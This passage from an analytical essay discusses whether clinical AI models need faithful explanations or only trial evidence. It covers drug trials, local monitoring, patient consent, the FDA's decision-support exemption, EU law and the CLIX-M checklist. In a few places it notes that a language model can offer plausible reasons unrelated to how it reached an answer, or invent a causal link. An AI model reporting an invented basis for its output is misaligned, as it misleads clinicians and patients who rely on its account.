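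The trial supports London's preference for testing, but it also shows that the choice of outcome matters, because the drugs were a success when judged by extra beats. Hatherley and colleagues objected to London's view that a model's accuracy may be a similar stand-in for what patients need. A sepsis model might identify more cases and still save nobody if the alerts come too late. London's proposal addresses this objection because he asks for trials with clinically meaningful outcomes, but an AUC from old records doesn't meet that standard.

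Many medical AI products had not met that standard either. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most of those cleared in the United States had qualified as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. A hospital that accepts such a product because "we don't know how lithium works either" is assuming the product has trial evidence, which it may not.

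### How a model differs from a drug

A drug's molecule is the same in every hospital, and a model can be just as fixed. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025; this is Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who wrote about the gas law) points out that once a developer stops a model from learning, the same input always produces the same output. But the inputs change. A new scanner can alter every image, and a new testing policy can change what a missing blood result means. The COVID-19 networks described earlier were almost perfect on X-rays from familiar sources and much worse on others. If the developer updates the model, results from testing the old version may no longer apply.

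Drugs are also used in unfamiliar conditions, since patients in a clinic are often older and sicker than those in trials. But doctors have some idea which changes in a patient, such as failing kidneys, might change how a drug works. Few would suspect that the letter in the corner of an X-ray could affect a model's diagnosis.

A trial result is also an average, while a clinician has to judge one patient. Suppose a sepsis model is right for 900 of 1,000 test patients, but 50 of the 1,000 are on dialysis and the model is right for 30 of those. For a doctor with a dialysis patient, the relevant accuracy is 60% rather than the overall 90%, and with so few patients the true figure could be between about 45% and 75%. The test may have included no pregnant dialysis patients, in which case there would be no figure for them.

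Knowing what the model uses could help here, as in the earlier albumin example, but only if the explanation is faithful. A doctor who learned that the model relies heavily on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, would expect false alarms in dialysis patients without waiting for 50 cases.

Similarly, nobody knew why encainide and flecainide had caused extra deaths in the arrhythmia trial, and *Preliminary report* states that it was unknown whether the results applied to other patients. It was also unclear whether moricizine was dangerous. Its early results showed no significant increase in deaths, so the trial continued with that drug alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules to recruit higher-risk patients. They stopped this part too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths. If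 they had understood the biological mechanism behind the first deaths, they might have known sooner whether to expect more.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of a mechanism as well as statistics, a theory discussed in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026). They argue that statistics alone may reflect a coincidental correlation, and that a mechanism alone may not have the expected effect. The arrhythmia drugs are a good example of the second problem. The first argument is more debatable, because a good randomised trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows how. Most clinical models learn from past patient records, which don't provide that assurance.

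Cinà and colleagues call the comparison with drugs misguided for another reason. Hospitals allow only trained specialists to operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail. They add that doctors' tolerance of unexplained drugs may itself be a problem rather than a standard to copy. Supporters of black boxes reply by pointing out that clinicians rely on MRI scans every day without being able to explain how the scanner works. But engineers and physicists can explain it and trace a strange shadow to its cause, which often nobody can do for a neural network.

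### Local tests, monitoring and uncertainty estimates

Supporters of testing reply that a hospital can run a new model in the background and compare its predictions with what happens to patients before showing any predictions to clinicians. This would catch many failures caused by a different scanner or patient population, and no one would have to explain the model.

It works best for common types of patient. A hospital needs about 140 patients to measure an accuracy of around 90% to within five percentage points. It needs about 370 to do the same for the dialysis patients, for whom the accuracy is around 60%. A hospital that treats 50 such patients a year would need more than seven years, and the model would probably have changed by then.

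Monitoring can continue after the model goes into use, but the model's success can then distort the results. Suppose a deterioration alert goes off for 100 patients, 60 of whom would have deteriorated without help. If nurses act on the alerts and prevent 40 of those cases, only 20 patients deteriorate. The alert now appears to be wrong 80% of the time, although it is no less accurate than before. Treatment had also hidden the risk in the pneumonia records. Developers also can't tell from a fall in measured accuracy what caused it. To find the cause, they would need the kind of audit that DeGrave's team carried out on X-ray and skin classifiers.

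A model's output can also include a measure of uncertainty. Hatherley and colleagues mention low-confidence outputs as a way to make users less inclined to believe a prediction. A hospital can check the confidence figures by taking all the patients given, say, a 77% chance of a disease and seeing whether about 77% of them had it. Giving each patient a separate figure deals with part of the problem of averages. But the figures may be badly wrong for patients unlike those in the check. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, like the one that labelled a photograph of a dog and a cat as an airliner.

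Babic and colleagues suggest letting clinicians change the inputs and see what the model does, which is something between testing and explaining. A doctor who doubts a sepsis score could enter a normal creatinine and watch whether the score falls. This is a small ablation test, so it provides real information about the model. Like other ablation tests, it can miss a feature's influence when other features carry the same information. It is also much easier to do with a list of blood results than with a scan.

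These methods can show whether a model is reliable for most patients. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it prevents a model from working in new settings or clinicians from using it well. On that view, a hospital needs an explanation more when it is about to use a model on unfamiliar patients than when it has strong local evidence that the model works.

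### Responsibility, shared decisions and the right to object

Some arguments for explanation would apply even to a model with an excellent record. Holm accepts that testing can give a clinician good reason to believe an output, but argues that this isn't always enough to justify acting on it, because the clinician is responsible for the evidence she uses and for fitting it to a particular patient.

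Whether a doctor needs a faithful explanation of a model's output depends on how she uses it. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. If the output is pneumonia and the doctor confirms it by examining the patient and ordering tests, she can justify the treatment with that evidence, without knowing how the model produced the output. If she instead abandons her own diagnosis because the output differs from it, she is relying on the model itself, and needs either its track record with similar patients or a faithful account of what it used. An explanation that was only plausible would make her feel that she had checked the output when she hadn't.

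Holm's argument is strongest for decisions that doctors and patients make together. He borrows an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which a black box ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It lists the likely side effects but doesn't explain why this option is better than the others. Knowing that the system is very accurate wouldn't help her much in deciding.

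But she mostly lacks information about the treatments. She needs to know how likely the cancer is to return with each option and how each would affect her life. She could learn this from good studies even if nobody understood the network. She also needs to know what the system counts as a good result, because one that ranks treatments only by survival may recommend an operation she would refuse. Its developers can tell her that without a post-hoc explanation. But if the doctor says, "It recommended this because your tumour is aggressive," she might agree to surgery for that reason, so both the claim about her tumour and the claim about the system must be true. If a text generator made up the link between the tumour and the recommendation, the doctor has misinformed her.

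The review of 34 papers gives reasons to doubt that consent requires an explanation of the AI. Patients already consent to treatment for conditions whose cause is unknown, and to treatment based on diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. These examples are a good reply to anyone who demands a full account of the mechanism, but a weaker one to a patient who asks why the doctor set aside her own first opinion and followed the AI.

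Ploug and Holm list questions that patients might reasonably ask when AI has contributed to a diagnosis. How good is the AI? What information about me did it use? Is it racially biased? Which other diagnoses did you consider? Doctors can answer most of these from test results or their own notes, but almost none from a plausible paragraph about symptoms. Other questions are about the model's output for this patient, such as why it gave one diagnosis rather than another. Ploug and Holm argue that current methods answer these badly because they mostly describe which features affect the system's output in general. LIME and SHAP do score features for individual predictions, so that criticism is too broad, but a list of scores for one diagnosis still doesn't explain why the model didn't give the other.

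Patients who want to contest a decision most need faithful reasons. Babic and colleagues doubt the value of explanations but make an exception for systems that ration care, such as one that uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine. They recommend that such systems use an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate. As an alternative, the review suggests that a person make the final decision with the AI's help and explain it to the patient. This works only if that person doesn't just approve the model's ranking and supply a reason afterwards.

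Suppose a patient is refused a machine and told by letter that his kidney function is too good. He finds that the laboratory mixed up his blood sample, has the test repeated, and appeals with the correct result. If the model ranked him low because of his age, the new result won't help him. He has used his appeal to contest the wrong reason, and nobody has told him the real one, which he might have challenged.

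## The US rule on software whose basis a clinician can review

In the United States, software that recommends a treatment can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other things, it lets a doctor review the basis for the recommendation. Congress created this exemption in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final guidance interpreting the exemption in 2022 and revised it twice in January 2026. It issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, so developers can meet the Act's conditions in other ways.

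Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption is still legal, but it is a device, and the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective before it is sold. A device could be a complete black box if the evidence were good enough. The exemption therefore replaces some of the regulator's scrutiny with the clinician's.

### The four conditions

The exemption covers software only if the developer:

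1. does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body
2. intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines
3. intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
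4. intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient

The first condition excludes all the X-ray, skin and MRI models described earlier, however good their explanations are. Software that works from a radiologist's written report can still qualify. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, so a single blood glucose result is medical information, but the output of a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, as are hourly heart rate and oxygen readings. The Australian prototype that warned of deterioration would probably be a device, with or without its list of three factors.

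The second condition requires accepted medical sources to support the relevance of the information the software uses. The FDA gives the example of a heart risk calculator that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. If the developer adds genetic variants with no established relevance, the FDA would regulate the calculator as a device.

The third condition rules out software for patients. The FDA also reads it as ruling out software that gives one specific answer instead of options, which would exclude most risk scores. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of a Senate committee, thought the 2022 guidance added limits that weren't in the Act. Since January, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate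 and the software meets the other conditions. At a briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that this can include a single risk score.

### What the software should show

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
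- the information it needs, why that information is relevant, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

Most of this describes the software in general. The FDA adds that it also helps the clinician if she can see how the software applied its logic to her individual patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

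One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a patient's record and mammography report and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and discloses its overall performance. But the doctor can't tell exactly what information it considers, or whether the training cases resembled her own patients. She also has no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations." The FDA would therefore treat the software as a device.

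Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Sepsis alarms are devices for this reason, as are tools that predict a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. The official at the March briefing said some other 24-hour predictions might pass, and use in acute care doesn't automatically make software a device.

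Faruq and Deoras (2026) note in the slides for that briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that time pressure used to count under both the third and fourth conditions but now counts only under the fourth. The change does not help developers of urgent alarms, because the FDA's new leniency applies only to software that meets the fourth condition.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee a good review, as the results of the Michigan trial suggest.

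### A dose tool and a neural network

Suppose a guideline recommends halving the dose of a blood thinner for patients who meet two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5. A hypothetical dosing tool recommends half the usual dose for an 84-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.1. It displays her three values, marks the two criteria she meets, and links to the guideline.

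The second invented product is a neural network that uses age and the latest blood results to estimate the risk that a patient with kidney disease will need dialysis within two years. For one patient, it shows a risk of 38% and the five features with the highest SHAP scores. The developer also describes the training data and validation studies.

| Condition | Dose tool | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
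| No images, signals or patterns | Passes | Passes, unless it analyses a series of readings |
| Uses medical information | Passes | Passes if accepted sources support every input |
| Offers recommendations to a professional | Gives one dose, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if no other dose is appropriate | Gives one score, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if a single score is appropriate |
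| Lets the professional review the basis | Passes | Uncertain |

The second condition could be a serious obstacle for other networks. The intensive care network described earlier would meet it only if an accepted source showed that a priest's visit is relevant.

On the fourth condition, the doctor can repeat the dose tool's whole calculation in a few seconds. If the tool had read the woman's weight as 155 kg, the doctor would see the wrong value. If a programming error had miscounted the criteria, the doctor's own calculation would give a different dose from the tool's. The tool calculates the dose with the rule it shows on the screen, so by reviewing that rule, the doctor also reviews how the tool works.

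With the network, she can confirm that the five values are in the patient's chart and that each matters in kidney disease, but she can't derive the 38% from them. The list would still help the product qualify, because it supplies the key variables that the mammography software lacked. In *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance*, the law firm Snell & Wilmer similarly expects black-box models to have difficulty qualifying unless they include explainability features that allow a genuine independent assessment. But some versions of SHAP assign importance to features that a model never uses, and the FDA doesn't specify how developers should calculate or check such a list.

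### Faithful or only reviewable

The Act doesn't define "the basis" for a recommendation. In ordinary English, something that played no part in producing a recommendation isn't its basis, so a made-up list of features would not qualify, even if it looked sensible. The FDA's remark about variables that "influenced" the recommendations supports this reading.

But "the basis" could also mean the medical grounds for the advice, and several of the FDA's examples concern such grounds. In one, software ranks chemotherapy drugs, and the developer has to identify the clinical studies behind the ranking, explain how it selected them and summarise their strength. The condition is meant to let a doctor make up her own mind, and she could do that using those studies even if the software had produced its ranking in some other way. On this reading, a language model could qualify by writing a sound, well-referenced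 argument that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The official at the March briefing said that software using a language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review, but didn't say whether the reasons it gives must be the ones that led to its answer.

The first reading is more convincing for a list of contributing features, because such a list is a claim about the computation. The choice of reading may make little difference in practice, since the FDA doesn't ask for evidence that a displayed basis is faithful. It may ask for usability testing if it doubts that a product meets the fourth condition, but it has no specific recommendations for that testing. A usability test would normally show whether clinicians can understand and use the display, and a plausible but invented basis could do very well on it.

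A regulator could test much more. In a proposed research framework, which is not agency policy, Lago and colleagues at the FDA describe a "white box" check that runs the explanation method on a simple model whose reasoning is already known. For example, the developer of the kidney network could apply its scoring software to a formula that uses only creatinine. If the software listed potassium as a contributor, it would be a poor guide to what a model uses.

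They also describe removing features one by one in order of importance. For the kidney network, a regulator could take several hundred patient records, replace the listed features with typical values, and measure how much the risk scores change. The controls suggested earlier for language models would also help, especially replacing all five listed features together and comparing the result with that of replacing five unlisted ones.

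Lago and colleagues would then have medical professionals do the task with the explanation and without it, to see whether the explanation makes them faster or more accurate. Because the rule is meant to stop clinicians from relying primarily on software, the regulator should also measure how often they accept right and wrong recommendations. The framework doesn't set a pass mark for any of these tests, because the acceptable level depends on the application.

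In practice, though, a developer can usually decide for itself that its software is exempt and start selling it without submitting the model to the FDA, because exempt software isn't a device. The developer can ask the FDA for an opinion, but it has less reason to ask if its explanations are weak.

### European law

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, generally treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, and a good explanation doesn't exempt the device. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable," its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the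 system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it.

Neither article mentions faithfulness. Article 14 gives some support for requiring faithful explanations, because a doctor is unlikely to interpret an output correctly from a false explanation of it. But the words "where applicable" suggest that a system could comply without explaining individual predictions.

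These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. It moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* (2026), written shortly before the amendment's adoption, gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

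Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. It covers only a separate list of uses, which excludes systems that are high-risk solely because they are medical devices. The list includes emergency triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. The patient who was refused a dialysis machine might therefore have this right, depending on who used the system and why.

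EU data protection law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. People subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved." In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed a customer's credit. The court held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how.

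An explanation would fail this test if it attributed the result to data the system never used, or if it was faithful but nobody could follow it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a complex formula or an algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to reporting an ablation test. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

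The ruling is about credit and probably has limited reach in medicine. If a doctor weighs a risk score against other evidence and makes the decision herself, the decision may not count as automated.

### A checklist for clinical explanations

Researchers have also proposed standards for developers and journals. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items to report when a clinical system explains its output. The checklist draws on earlier research and a qualitative study of how to reduce ethical risks in clinical AI.

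For the three items on plausibility, clinicians rate on four-point scales whether an explanation is relevant to the task, whether it fits medical knowledge and their own reasoning, and whether they can act on it. Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the ratings together because each measures something different.

No item covers faithfulness separately. The item that sounds closest, "correctness", compares explanations with a known right answer, as a test of a model's accuracy does. For images, Brankovic and colleagues suggest the overlap and hit-rate measures that Saporta's group used on chest X-rays. These measures assess plausibility.

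Under other items, developers should report whether explanations change when they retrain the model and whether different explanation methods agree. These checks could indirectly reveal an unfaithful explanation, but neither stability nor agreement proves that an explanation is faithful. The "causal validity" item concerns whether an explanation captures causes, such as what makes a patient deteriorate. Brankovic and colleagues warn that SHAP and LIME do not establish causes. They call the checklist provisional and plan to revise it with a wider group of experts, so they could still add a test of faithfulness.

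Brankovic and colleagues recommend displaying only highly relevant variables that clinicians can act on, which could make explanations less faithful. Length of stay, for example, predicts deterioration, but they consider it less useful to display because a doctor can't do anything about it. They would allow it as optional context. But if length of stay were the main reason for a patient's high score, a doctor who saw only the other variables would be reviewing an incomplete basis for the score. Under the US rule, the FDA could object to leaving out a key variable.
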